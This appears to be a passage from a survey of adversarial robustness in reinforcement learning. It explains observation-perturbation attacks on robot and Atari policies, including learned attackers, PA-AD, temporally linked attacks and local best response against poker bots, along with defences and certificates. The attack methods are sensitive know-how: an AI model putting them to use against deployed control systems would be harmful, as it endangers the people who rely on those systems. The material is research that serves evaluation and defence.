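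On Ant, the snooping attack was enough to change the ranking of the agents, even though it is not the strongest attack and needs only recorded episodes of the agent at work. But it understated the size of the problem, since the ordinary agent still kept about two thirds of its unattacked return.

The hardened agent also scores higher under noise than with no attack. A common measure of robustness is the attacked return as a share of the unattacked return. For this agent it would be 116% under noise, although the learned attacker reduces the return by more than 40%.

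### Training against a learned attacker

If a learned attacker finds weaknesses that other attacks miss, training against it should also produce a more robust policy. Earlier work had trained policies on weaker attacks with poor results. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a Hopper agent trained on the critic attack scored 2681 against that attack but only 291 against the learned one. A Hopper agent trained without any attack scored 636 against the learned attack.

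Their own method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), holds the policy fixed while improving the attacker, then holds the attacker fixed while improving the policy, and repeats this for millions of time steps. The policy therefore keeps training against an attacker that has adapted to a recent version of it.

Many of their agents also have a memory, a network that carries information from one time step to the next. Memory helps because a policy facing a fixed attacker can no longer see the true state, but can often infer it from earlier observations and its own past actions. On the grid, a policy with only eight memory states almost cancelled the attack. However, Zhang and colleagues computed that policy for one particular attacker, and did not report how it did against a new attacker trained against it.

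Ant separates the contributions of the parts. The figures are the lowest average returns under any of the six attacks.

| Ant agent | No attack | Worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5687 | −872 |
| Memory only | 5696 | −513 |
| ATLA, no memory | 4894 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 5612 | 716 |
| Hardened (SA-PPO) | 4292 | 2511 |
| ATLA with memory and the SA-PPO penalty | 5359 | 3765 |

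Memory alone helped little. Alternating training alone helped much less than the SA-PPO penalty on this robot, but alternating training with memory did better than the penalty on Hopper and Walker2d. Combining all three worked best on all four robots and recovered most of the unattacked performance that SA-PPO had lost on Ant.

That last result bears on the long-running question of whether a robust policy has to perform worse when nobody attacks. A state-adversarial process may have no single policy that is best against its own strongest attacker in every state. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that this problem affects very few states in complex tasks. They prove that if no permitted false observation changes which action is best, the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust one.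 The grid does not meet this condition, because the best move can differ between neighbouring cells. Their proof also assumes a finite list of actions, while a robot's motor commands vary continuously. But the Ant results fit their view that much of the loss in performance comes from training methods and need not be permanent.

### What white-box knowledge adds

Zhang and colleagues wrote that the strongest of their hundreds of attackers determines an agent's true robustness. Sun and colleagues soon found a stronger attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), which uses the policy's parameters to make the attacker's learning problem smaller.

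The black-box attacker on Ant has to learn a shift for each of 111 sensors at every time step. PA-AD divides the work between a director and an actor. The director is trained by reinforcement learning to choose what the victim should be made to do next. The actor, which needs no training, uses the gradient of the victim's network to calculate which false observation within the budget brings the victim's action closest to that target. In the water tank, the director would learn at which temperatures the heater should be made to turn on, and the actor would calculate which false reading turns it on.

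The director therefore searches over the victim's actions, and Ant has only eight motor commands. The search shrinks much more in video games, where an observation is a whole image and there are at most 18 actions. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director and actor together still form a strongest possible attack, so in principle dividing the task does not weaken the attack.

The black-box attacker could therefore match PA-AD if its training reached the best response. White-box knowledge here reduces the search needed but doesn't change the true worst case. With the same budget and number of training steps, PA-AD lowered the ordinary Ant agent's return to −2580, compared with −872 before. Sun and colleagues then attacked agents that earlier papers had presented as robust. In each cell below, the first number is the lowest return under the earlier attacks in their comparison, and the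 second is the return under PA-AD. "ATLA" refers to the version with memory and the SA-PPO penalty.

| Robot | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1076 → 856 | 1772 → 1232 | 1529 → 2521 |
| Walker2d | 2908 → 1042 | 3239 → 1224 | 3450 → 2248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3028 → 2512 | 4806 → 2576 | 4872 → 3840 |
| Ant | 2511 → −1296 | 3765 → 220 | 3694 → 2986 |

Under attack, the return of the earlier work's best Ant agent fell from 3765 to 220, although the agent, the task and the budget were unchanged. The published figure of 3765 was a very loose upper bound on the agent's worst-case return, even though it came from more than a hundred attackers. Those attackers were also of the kind that ATLA had trained the agent to resist.

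PA-ATLA, in the last column, is alternating training against PA-AD. Its agents have the highest worst score on every robot. But because they were trained against PA-AD, the second numbers in that column probably overstate their robustness. On Hopper, the older black-box attack lowers the PA-ATLA agent's score by about 1000 points more than PA-AD does. It also does more damage than PA-AD to the ordinary HalfCheetah agent. An evaluator who has the stronger attack, PA-AD, should therefore still run the older one.

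The search for a good attacker is unreliable. On Walker2d, Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings for each attack. An ordinary agent scores 4472 without an attack. Only one of the 216 black-box attackers reduced its score to between 1000 and 2000, and most left it between 4000 and 4500. Someone who trained a single attacker would most likely have called this agent robust. Even 100 combinations chosen at random would have missed that one more often than not. With PA-AD, about a fifth of the combinations reduced the score below 2000.

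Sun and colleagues report that training one attacker for Ant takes 4.88 hours on a graphics processor with the black-box method and 3.76 hours with PA-AD. At those rates, 100 black-box attackers take about 490 hours, and the 50 PA-AD attackers that they trained take about 190. A company with a product to protect could spare that much computing time, and so could a determined attacker who has a copy of the policy and a simulator. Sun and colleagues consider PA-AD more useful to defenders, who always have the parameters of their own policy.

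The gap was even wider in Atari games. A Pong program that normally wins 21–0 lost by the maximum score under PA-AD, while the black-box attacker hardly affected it after equally long training. The attack budget was 0.0002 on a scale where 1 is full brightness, far less than one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image (1/255, or about 0.004). To make changes that small, an attacker would have to tamper with the numbers inside the program, not the picture on a screen.

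PA-AD sharply lowers some agents' scores but barely affects others. One RoadRunner agent, trained with a method called RADIAL, scored at least 9808 under all the older attacks at a budget of 3/255 but only 1366 under PA-AD. Another agent, trained with RADIAL on a different learning algorithm, kept almost all of its return. In BankHeist, none of the attacks at 1/255 noticeably harmed one agent. This agrees with an earlier proof that, in over 98% of cases, no permitted change could alter that agent's action.

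### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

According to *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, training an attacker alongside the policy roughly doubles the computation and may overfit the policy to that one attacker. A PA-ATLA walker learned to hop on one leg, which the paper suggests may be a sign of this overfitting.

Its alternative, WocaR-RL, does not train an attacker. For each state, it calculates which actions any false observation within the budget could cause, assumes the worst of them will happen, and does the same for every later step in the episode. An exact calculation would give the worst-case return. The method uses a faster one that may include actions no attacker could cause, so it gives a lower bound on that return. Because a neural network learns these values from past experience, they can guide training but do not certify the policy's worst-case return.

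The resulting walker scored 20% higher than the PA-ATLA walker under the strongest attack, after training on about half as much data. It walked with its body low, which looks like a more general defence than hopping. But Zheng and colleagues' exploring attacker later brought down a walker that had learned the same posture.

### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) lists two learned attacks, PA-AD and the attack by Zhang and colleagues now usually called SA-RL, as established adaptive attacks, followed by attacks that link their alterations over time. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) presents another alternating training method, designed to learn from stored experience. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts false observations among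 the most studied attacks on trained policies.

General-purpose testing tools have not kept up. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) reports that most groups write their own test code and choose their own budgets and measures, which makes results hard to compare. It introduces an open-source library that is meant to fix this. The library's first benchmark covers 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence over 115,200 episodes of a lunar-landing task and a motorway-driving task. All three attacks (FGSM, PGD and JSMA) use the policy's gradient to cause the largest error at the current time step. The benchmark contains no learned attacker, and the paper leaves black-box attacks and adversarial training to future work.

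Their score for each combination averages the return over budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divides it by the unattacked result, so that 1 means no loss. Several of the results show why such a score needs care:

- One lunar-landing agent scored between 1.28 and 1.47 when attacked. Mohan and colleagues warn that this is not robustness. The agent was poor to begin with, small disturbances happened to help it, and it collapsed at larger budgets, which the average conceals.
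- One driving agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every defence. A policy that ignores its observations and always does the same thing would get this score too, so the figure alone cannot show that the agent is robust.
- Another lunar-landing agent lost more to FGSM, which takes a single gradient step (0.793), than to PGD, which takes ten smaller ones (0.848). Causing a larger error at each time step may not have lowered the return further. Or PGD may have used less of its budget, since its default steps reach the limit only if all ten point the same way.

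A more basic limitation of the defence tests is that the attacks are adapted to the policy but not to the defence. The library alters the observation before passing it through the defence, and the attacks take their gradients from the policy alone. Averaging the last three observations raised one agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, and Mohan and colleagues call this the most reliable defence for the landing task. An attacker who knew about the averaging could plan for it, so 0.752 is an upper bound on the score against such an attacker. Two defences that try to detect or trim suspicious readings harmed the landing agents more than the attacks did. Negative results like these are more secure, since a prepared attacker can only do more damage.

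Other recent work does adapt the attack to the agent. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, notes that apparent robustness can depend strongly on the test procedure and recommends adaptive attacks. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attack DreamerV3, an agent of this type that takes camera images as input and keeps an internal memory of what it has seen. Their threat model is unusually complete. The attacker knows the policy's parameters, can change each pixel by up to 24/255, sees only present and past images, and has time for only a few gradient steps before the agent acts.

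The maximal action difference attack, which had reduced the ordinary Ant agent's return by more than two thirds, reduced this agent's return on a walking task by 1.84%. The agent's memory dilutes disturbances that change from one image to the next. Adding the same precomputed pattern to every image reduced its return by 23%, and the attack that Wang and colleagues designed to target its memory reduced it by 26%.

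## Preparing a policy for attacks it has not met

Several robots in the previous section looked safe until someone tried a new attack. Designers can train a policy on an attack once it is known, but not on one that nobody has thought of. To handle unknown attacks, researchers have proposed either letting the policy adapt while it is in use or proving a minimum return that holds for every attack within a stated budget.

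### False readings that change slowly

The attackers in the previous section could raise a reading at one time step and lower it at the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, point out that real disturbances rarely behave like this. Wind that blows from one side now will probably blow from the same side a moment later. They therefore give the attacker a second limit. If p_t is the alteration to the observation at time step t, then

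‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄.

The first limit, ε, is the usual perturbation budget. The second, ε̄, limits how far each alteration can be from the one before, and they usually set it to a fifth of ε. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε it has no effect, because two alterations within the budget cannot be further apart than that.

The linked attacker is weaker in theory, because the unlinked attacker can do everything the linked one can. The worst-case return against linked attacks therefore cannot be lower than against unlinked ones. The hardened policies had also trained with the same ε, so a linked attack is a new attack of a type their designers had already prepared for.

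Liang and colleagues nevertheless found that linked attacks did serious damage to hardened policies. One robot trained with WocaR-RL, the method that estimates the worst case without an attacker, kept its body roughly stable under unlinked attacks but tended to fall to one side under linked ones. The table shows a variant in which each alteration must stay close to the average of the last ten. PA-ATLA agents had trained against PA-AD, the strongest attack in the previous section. Their scores under PA-AD, in the first column, come from Sun and colleagues.

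| Robot | PA-ATLA, unlinked PA-AD | PA-ATLA, linked attack | WocaR-RL, linked attack | GRAD, linked attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2521 | 2334 | 2256 | 2869 |
| Walker2d | 2248 | 2137 | 2619 | 3134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3840 | 3669 | 4228 | 4439 |
| Ant | 2986 | 2689 | 3229 | 3617 |

The PA-ATLA agents' scores fall by another 4% to 10%. These differences are small compared with the variation between episodes, and the first column comes from a separate set of experiments. On Hopper, the older black-box attack is much more damaging than either. But if unlinked PA-AD had been the best response to these agents, a more restricted attacker could not have lowered their scores further.

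The restricted attacker can win partly because a robot can recover between pushes when false readings push it left and then right, but not when they push it steadily in one direction. Likewise, a single fixed pattern harmed the camera-guided DreamerV3 agent more than disturbances that changed with every image did.

The other reason is that the attacker has less to search. In the water tank, a limit of 2 degrees lets the attacker choose one of five whole-degree shifts each minute, which gives about 9.8 million different sequences over ten minutes. If the shift may change by only 1 degree a minute, about 39,000 sequences remain, making the search about 250 times smaller. The most damaging attack possible, which lowers every reading by 2 degrees, is still among them.

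When Liang and colleagues varied the limit ε̄ in attacks on a WocaR-RL policy, the attack did the most damage at 0.02 and less as they loosened the limit. A perfect attacker would never do less damage with more freedom, so the attackers with more freedom must have trained less well. An evaluator looking for the worst case should therefore train attackers both with and without artificial restrictions.

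Their own defence, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of policies and another of attackers. In each round it trains a new policy against a mixture of the attackers and a new attacker against a mixture of the policies, until neither side can gain much. On average, its policies scored 45% higher under linked sensor attacks than the strongest alternative. However, GRAD had already trained against linked attackers. The proof that its training reaches an approximate equilibrium requires a finite list of actions, which robots with continuous motor commands don't have.

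A different type of change still reduced GRAD's return sharply. When Liang and colleagues restricted the range of a motor in HalfCheetah's back, GRAD's return fell from 6047 to 1369. Two versions of a method designed for changes in the environment itself scored lower, at 768 and 1143, so much of this loss may have been unavoidable.

### The price of training for the worst case

One response to missed attacks is to train against ever stronger attackers. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) object in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* that policies trained for the worst case are often too cautious when nobody attacks. For example, the hardened Ant agent in the previous section scored well below the ordinary one when neither was attacked.

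*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same objection and gives two reasons to expect weaker attacks in practice. The first is that an attacker may have to get past well-protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly they can interfere. An evaluator can check whether this holds for a particular system. The second is that the strongest attack is hard to learn, but this is less reliable because attack methods improve, as they did with PA-AD.

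A policy can also learn less from an attacker who is too strong. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. If the attacker corrupts all the robot's observations on the bridge, the robot can never cross, however long it trains, so it gets no reward to learn from. The same attack might do little harm in open terrain. In the paper's small grid example, a standard worst-case method produced a policy that avoided the path to the goal altogether.

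Their solution is to limit the attacker by what they leave achievable, not by a fixed ε. At every state, a policy that has adapted to the attack must still be able to earn at least

worst + α × (normal − worst),

where "normal" is the best achievable return with no attack and "worst" is the best achievable return under the strongest attack. If these are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, the attack has to leave at least 68 within reach. Because nobody can calculate these values exactly for a robot, Schott and colleagues train a network to estimate the return for each attack strength. They then base the strength at each time step on the largest one that meets the condition. The attacker becomes gentle on the bridge and rough in the open.

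They tested this on HalfCheetah with three training runs per setting. Policies trained against attacks of one fixed strength resisted attacks of that strength, but resisted much weaker or stronger ones less well. Training with random strengths gave broader but weaker protection. The policy trained with α = 0.6 outperformed both at every strength tested and with no attack.

These results probably overstate robustness, because they come from attacks that follow the gradient one step at a time, not from learned attackers. The restriction on attacks should apply only during training, since someone attacking the finished robot has no reason to follow it. Tests of that robot therefore have to use attacks at full strength.

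### Several policies instead of one

Another way to avoid the trade-off is to train several policies and choose among them during deployment, so that no single policy has to suit every attacker. Liu and colleagues propose a method called PROTECTED that does this.

The tank shows why this might help. Its original rule turns the heater on at a reading of 60 or below, and the repaired rule at 59 or below. These are the returns when the attacker does the same thing all the time:

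| Attack | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Lower every reading by 2 degrees | 6 | 10 |
| Raise every reading by 2 degrees | 10 | 6 |

The two rules are equally bad by the worst-case standard, but an owner who has both and finds out which attack is under way can get 10 every time.

PROTECTED measures success by regret instead of worst-case return. Suppose the attacker uses attack ν_t in episode t and the owner uses policy π_t. Over T episodes,

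Regret(T) = max over π of Σ J(π, ν_t) − Σ J(π_t, ν_t).

The first sum is what the best single policy would have earned against the attacks that took place, and the second is what the owner earned. An owner who keeps the original rule for 100 episodes of lowered readings has a regret of 400. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The owner then does nearly as well as if they had known the best policy from the start, whether the attacks were strong, weak or absent.

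Liu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that guarantees this against every attacker needs, for some tasks, a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Their example is a task of H steps with two actions at each step. One action keeps the agent in a good state, and the other moves it to a bad state for the rest of the episode. The only reward comes at the end, if the agent is still in the good state. The attacker shows the same meaningless observation at every step, so an agent that doesn't already know the right actions cannot tell where it went wrong and can only try whole sequences. There are 2^H of these, which is 1,024 for 10 steps and more than a million for 20.

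This attack makes two very different states look identical. A small ε may prevent this where nearby states behave alike, as they often do in robotics. Liu and colleagues leave open whether it does, and instead set a weaker goal in which the owner competes only with the best policy in a small set.

Such a set is useful only if it contains a good policy for each attack. Its gap is the largest amount, over all allowed attacks, by which some policy outside the set could beat the best one inside. To keep the gap small, PROTECTED adds policies one at a time. Each new policy trains together with an attacker that looks for conditions in which the new policy beats the best existing one by the widest margin, rather than trying to lower the new policy's return. A policy is dominated if some mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Adding a dominated policy would gain nothing.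 In the tank, the set might start with the original rule. The repaired rule would beat it by 4 when the attacker lowers the readings, so the repaired rule would join the set.

During deployment, PROTECTED treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. It uses a standard algorithm called EXP3:

1. Draw a policy at random according to the current weights.
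2. Run it for a whole episode and record the return.
3. Divide that return by the probability of having drawn the policy, and add the result to the policy's running total. The division compensates policies that rarely get a turn.
4. Recalculate the weights, making each proportional to exp(η × total), where η sets the speed of adaptation.

With K policies and a reward of at most 1 per step, the expected average regret per episode is at most

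2H √(K ln K / T) + gap.

With five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is about 20% of the maximum return H. Halving it takes four times as many episodes. A small set of policies is also not guaranteed to be enough. Liu and colleagues construct tasks in which any set of fewer than 2^H policies leaves a gap of at least a quarter of one step's reward.

### Results against fixed and switching attackers

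In practice, Liu and colleagues needed only a few policies. They compared a set of five policies with single hardened policies on four robots, under four attacks: random noise, Robust Sarsa, the black-box learned attack and PA-AD. Each cell below gives the return with no attack, then the lowest return under the four attacks.

| Robot | PA-ATLA | WocaR-RL | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3449 → 1529 | 3616 → 2390 | 3652 → 2526 |
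| Walker2d | 4178 → 2248 | 4156 → 2722 | 6319 → 5803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6289 → 3840 | 6032 → 4269 | 7095 → 4411 |
| Ant | 5469 → 2986 | 5596 → 3164 | 5769 → 4312 |

PROTECTED has the highest scores in both conditions on every robot, although its leads under attack on Hopper and HalfCheetah are well within the variation between episodes. Its large lead on Walker2d is less certain because another table in the paper gives its score as 4239 instead of 5803. The 4239 may be a copying error, since that table lists the same figure for WocaR-RL's best run.

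PROTECTED may need extra episodes to reach these scores. In the tests, it found its best policy within 800 episodes. The attackers it trained against also used PA-AD's method, though with a different aim, so PA-AD was not a new type of attack for it.

The policies themselves seem to matter more than the switching. Liu and colleagues gave the same bandit algorithm a set of three earlier hardened policies (ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL). Under PA-AD, this set did only slightly better than WocaR-RL alone on three robots (e.g. 3246 against 3164 on Ant). They suggest that earlier training methods often get stuck on a mediocre policy, and that requiring each new policy to differ from the last avoids this. WocaR-RL's best run out of 21 matched or beat PROTECTED's best on Hopper and HalfCheetah, even though its typical run was worse.

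They also tested PROTECTED against attackers who switch between PA-AD and doing nothing. Some switched on a schedule, with periods of 100 to 1,000 episodes. Others switched with a probability of 20% to 80% every 50 episodes. On Ant, PROTECTED's average return stayed above that of two single hardened policies in all of these tests, and its weights shifted as the attacks started and stopped. But PROTECTED does better on Ant both with and without PA-AD, so it could have won these tests even if shifting its weights helped little.

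### An attacker who expects the adaptation

The switching attackers followed a timer or a random draw. None of them watched what PROTECTED was doing and reacted to it.

Liu and colleagues do describe an attacker who knows the whole set and expects the owner to find the best policy in it. This attacker looks for the attack ν that minimises

max over π in the set of J(π, ν),

which is the return of whichever policy copes best. Existing methods such as PA-AD can train this attacker. But the attacker still settles on one attack and keeps using it.

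In the tank, even one attack of this kind defeats the adaptation. The attacker lowers the reading by 2 degrees whenever the water is above 60, raises it by 2 whenever the water is below 60, and reports 60 truthfully. The honest first reading makes the original rule turn the heater on and the repaired rule leave it off. After that, the attacker pushes the water further in the direction it has already taken, and the return is 6 under either rule. No choice between the two rules helps. A policy that ignores the thermometer and simply alternates between on and off would still earn 10, so the gap of this set is at least 4. (The trick works only because nothing in this tank happens by chance.)

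An attacker can also change the attack between episodes. If they lower or raise all the readings at random, each rule earns 8 on average, and no method of choosing between the rules can do better. Regret stays close to zero because the best single rule would also have averaged about 8. Low regret therefore means only that the owner could not have done much better by sticking to one policy, and the return can still be low.

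The random draw in step 1 gives the owner some protection, because an attacker who knows the weights still does not know which policy will run next. The secret is new in every episode, so this fits Kerckhoffs's principle. But the draw happens before the episode starts, and an attacker who watches the first few actions may be able to work out which policy was drawn, as in the tank.

An attacker could also exploit timing by staying quiet until the weights favour the policy that does best without attacks, then attacking once. Belaire and colleagues object that adaptation over 800 full runs is impractical for a self-driving car, where adapting to an attacker after a catastrophe is too late. Their alternative works within the episode. At each time step, the agent considers which true states could lie behind the observation and how likely each one is, and it avoids actions that would turn out very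 badly if the observation is false. PROTECTED suits systems that run many short episodes and can tolerate losing some of them. Because its guarantee is on average regret, it does not suit a system that cannot tolerate even one bad episode.

### Noise and the proof for image classifiers

A certificate applies from the first episode. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, obtain one by adding random noise to every observation before it reaches the policy. They adapted the idea from image classification, where Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a proof in 2019.

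The classifier version adds normally distributed noise to every pixel. Many noisy copies of an image form a round cloud centred on the original. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the cloud moves slightly but keeps its size and shape. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so an answer that is very common in one cannot be rare in the other. The guarantee depends only on how far the cloud moves and how wide it is.

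This argument fails for a policy because the attacker can react during the episode. Suppose an episode has two steps. The policy receives the first observation plus noise and chooses an action. If the attacker can tell from that action whether the noise was high or low, it can raise the second observation in one case and lower it in the other. Part of the cloud of observation pairs then moves one way and part the other, so the cloud is no longer round with a shifted centre, and the classifier proof doesn't cover its new shape.

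Kumar and colleagues repair the proof by first showing that an attacker gains nothing from choosing at random, since at least one of the possible choices is as damaging as the random mixture. Then they work backwards from the end of the episode. Because the noise is the same in every direction, the worst-case bound depends on the size of an alteration but not its direction. They can therefore merge the last two alterations into one of the same combined size at the earlier step, without changing the bound. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first observation, when the attacker has seen no noise to react to.

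Over all possible tasks and policies, the worst result a reacting attacker can cause is no worse than the result of one large alteration at the start. In most real tasks, however, making all the allowed changes at the start would be a poor attack.

### The guarantee in numbers

The budget B in this proof covers the whole episode. It is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the alterations, and the attacker can spread it over the episode in any way. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the policy with added noise achieves some result with probability at least p when nobody attacks, then under any attack within the budget it achieves that result with probability at least

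Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For example, suppose a policy wins 95% of its games with noise of σ = 0.2, and the attacker has a budget of B = 0.2. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645, and subtracting B/σ = 1 leaves 0.645. Φ(0.645) is 0.74, so the policy still wins at least 74% of its games.

| Win rate without an attack | B = 0.1 | B = 0.2 | B = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 74% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% |

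More noise makes B/σ smaller, but it also makes the observations harder to use, which tends to lower p. The designer has to balance these effects, and trains the policy with the noise so that it learns to act on noisy observations.

The same formula also bounds the average return. For every possible score x, it limits how far an attacker can reduce the chance of scoring more than x, and adding up these chances gives the average. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a later method that bounds the average directly by optimisation. Kumar and colleagues estimate p from 10,000 episodes, and their bounds hold with 95% confidence.

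Earlier certificates, such as the one for the BankHeist agent in the previous section, checked each time step separately to prove that no permitted alteration could change the action. If the check fails at even one step, the certificate no longer gives a useful bound on the total reward. Policy smoothing allows individual actions to change, since some have little effect on the total reward. In Pong, for example, it makes little difference what the paddle does while the ball is moving away.

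### What the certificates achieved

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car), and the Atari games Freeway and Pong, with Pong shortened to a single point. They also built an attack for an attacker whose budget covers the whole episode. It uses the budget only at steps where the agent's own value estimates indicate that a wrong action would greatly reduce its future reward.

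In Cartpole and one-point Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed return was higher at some budgets than an ordinary agent's actual return under this attack. This comparison favours the ordinary agent, because a better attack with the same budget could lower its return further but could not push the smoothed agent's return below the guarantee.

When Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents, the returns stayed well above the guarantee. They could not tell whether the guarantee was too pessimistic or the attack too weak. The attack targeted the agent's average behaviour over 128 noise samples, but the agent acts on a single sample that the attacker cannot predict. The true worst-case return could be anywhere between the guarantee and the returns measured under attack.

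Kumar and colleagues describe a one-step game in which the attacker reduces the success rate to exactly the guaranteed level, so no proof can improve the formula for all tasks at once. A better bound would need assumptions about the particular task.

Full-length Pong shows why such assumptions matter. When the game continues until one side has 21 points, the certificate becomes useless. The formula allows for tasks in which one early alteration ruins everything that follows, but in Pong each point is almost independent of the ones before it. To affect every point, an attacker needs a total budget that grows with the square root of the number of points, about 4.6 times as much for 21 points as for one. A guarantee against that budget would require 4.6 times as much noise, which the agent can't tolerate.

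The simulated robots would have the same problem. An attacker who shifts each of Hopper's 11 readings by 0.075 for 1,000 steps uses a total budget of 0.075 × √11,000, or about 7.9. To keep B/σ at 1, the noise in each reading would need a standard deviation of 7.9, about 100 times the size of the attacker's changes. Policy smoothing can protect a short task, or one in which the attacker can interfere only briefly, but it offers little protection against someone who controls every sensor throughout a long episode.

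### Which unknown attacks each guarantee covers

The certificate does not depend on how the attacker chooses the alterations. It applies to linked and unlinked attacks, to PA-AD, and to methods not yet invented. The attacker may know the policy, the value of σ, and even all the noise from earlier steps, but must not know the current step's noise before choosing the alteration. A predictable random number generator would break the guarantee.

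The guaranteed minimum also declines gradually as the attack budget grows, with no abrupt drop at a limit set in training. The formula gives this minimum for every budget, so an evaluator can calculate the success rate guaranteed against an attacker twice as strong as expected. At B/σ = 2, a 95% success rate falls to a guaranteed 36%, and at B/σ = 4, to less than 1%.

The budget applies to each episode separately, which matters when an attacker can retry. If the policy's guaranteed chance of success is 74% per episode, its guaranteed chance of ten successes in a row is only 5%. An attacker who needs only one failure may get it within ten attempts even if the certificate is correct.

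A proof covers only attacks within the budget it assumes. Kumar and colleagues assume the attacker can alter each image only when it first arrives, so their proof doesn't cover someone who rewrites the images stored in the agent's memory, delays the readings, weakens a motor or opens a drain in the tank.

PROTECTED has a partial guarantee against these attacks. EXP3 uses only the returns, so it will move towards the best policy in its set even under a type of attack that nobody considered in training. However, the bound on the gap covers only the kind of false observations it was trained for. If the attack weakens a motor instead, the best of the five policies may be barely better than the others.

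In a game, an opponent can attack through its real moves, without falsifying what the policy observes. This uses none of the budget for altering observations, so a certificate against false observations gives no protection from such an opponent, including one trained solely to beat that policy.

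## Poker programs and simulated athletes against an opponent trained to beat them

In a two-player game, the rules limit an attacker who plays as the opponent, and there is no perturbation budget. The set A of allowed attackers contains every legal strategy, including those no sensible player would choose.

### Exploitability

Exploitability is how much worse a policy does against its best response than perfect play would. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and each player has a value v*, the highest average result they can guarantee against any opponent. The exploitability of a policy π is

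v* − W(π, A).

If both players' policies have an exploitability of zero, neither player can gain by switching policies, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In poker one seat has an advantage, so researchers average over both seats. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that the values of the two seats then cancel out, so researchers can calculate the average without knowing them.

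In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v* is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors each a quarter of the time. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25. Always playing rock would average 0 and always playing scissors −0.25, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

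Now suppose three other players hold a league, and each pair plays many games.

| Player | Average points against the two rivals, added up | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.25 | 1 |
| Even mix of all three | 0 | 0 |
| Half scissors, a quarter each of rock and paper | −0.25 | 0.25 |

In a rock-paper-scissors league where one player picks scissors too often and nobody picks paper often enough to punish rock, a player who always picks rock wins the league. An opponent who noticed the habit could beat that player every game by picking paper. A player who picks among the three moves at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent.

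Timbers and colleagues measured the same effect in Leduc poker, a game small enough to compute an exact best response. One trained program lost 0.72 chips per game to a nearly perfect strategy. The best response to the program would have won about 2.4 chips per game, so the nearly perfect strategy won only 30% of what was available. That strategy is designed to limit its own losses, not to exploit an opponent's mistakes. The trained program was slightly more exploitable than one that plays at random.

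### Local best response in no-limit poker

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players hold two private cards each, share up to five public cards, and may bet any amount in each of four rounds. The game has around 10^160 decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. The leading programs of 2016 solved a smaller game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, then translated each real situation into that smaller game.

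Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with an attacker called local best response, which looks only one action ahead:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of private cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would act this way with those cards. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
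3. For each action it could take, it calculates its expected winnings, assuming that the program may fold at once but that otherwise nobody bets again.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected winnings, or folds if none is above zero.

When the attacker has nothing to call, a bet of size a is worth

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × a],

where f is the chance that the program folds and w is the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't. With 10 chips in the pot, a bet of 10, f = 0.3 and w = 0.5, the bet is worth 6.5 chips. If the attacker would win 60% of the time without betting, checking is worth 6, so it bets.

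The attacker never sees the program's cards, but it needs to know how the program would play each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands. Giving the attacker this much knowledge is in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle. Because the attacker plays legal poker, it can't win more on average than the true best response, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

The table gives the programs' losses in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on average, because they alternate between paying a big blind and half a big blind.

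| Program | Loss when the attacker only calls or folds | Largest loss in any version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1048 | 5062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3302 |

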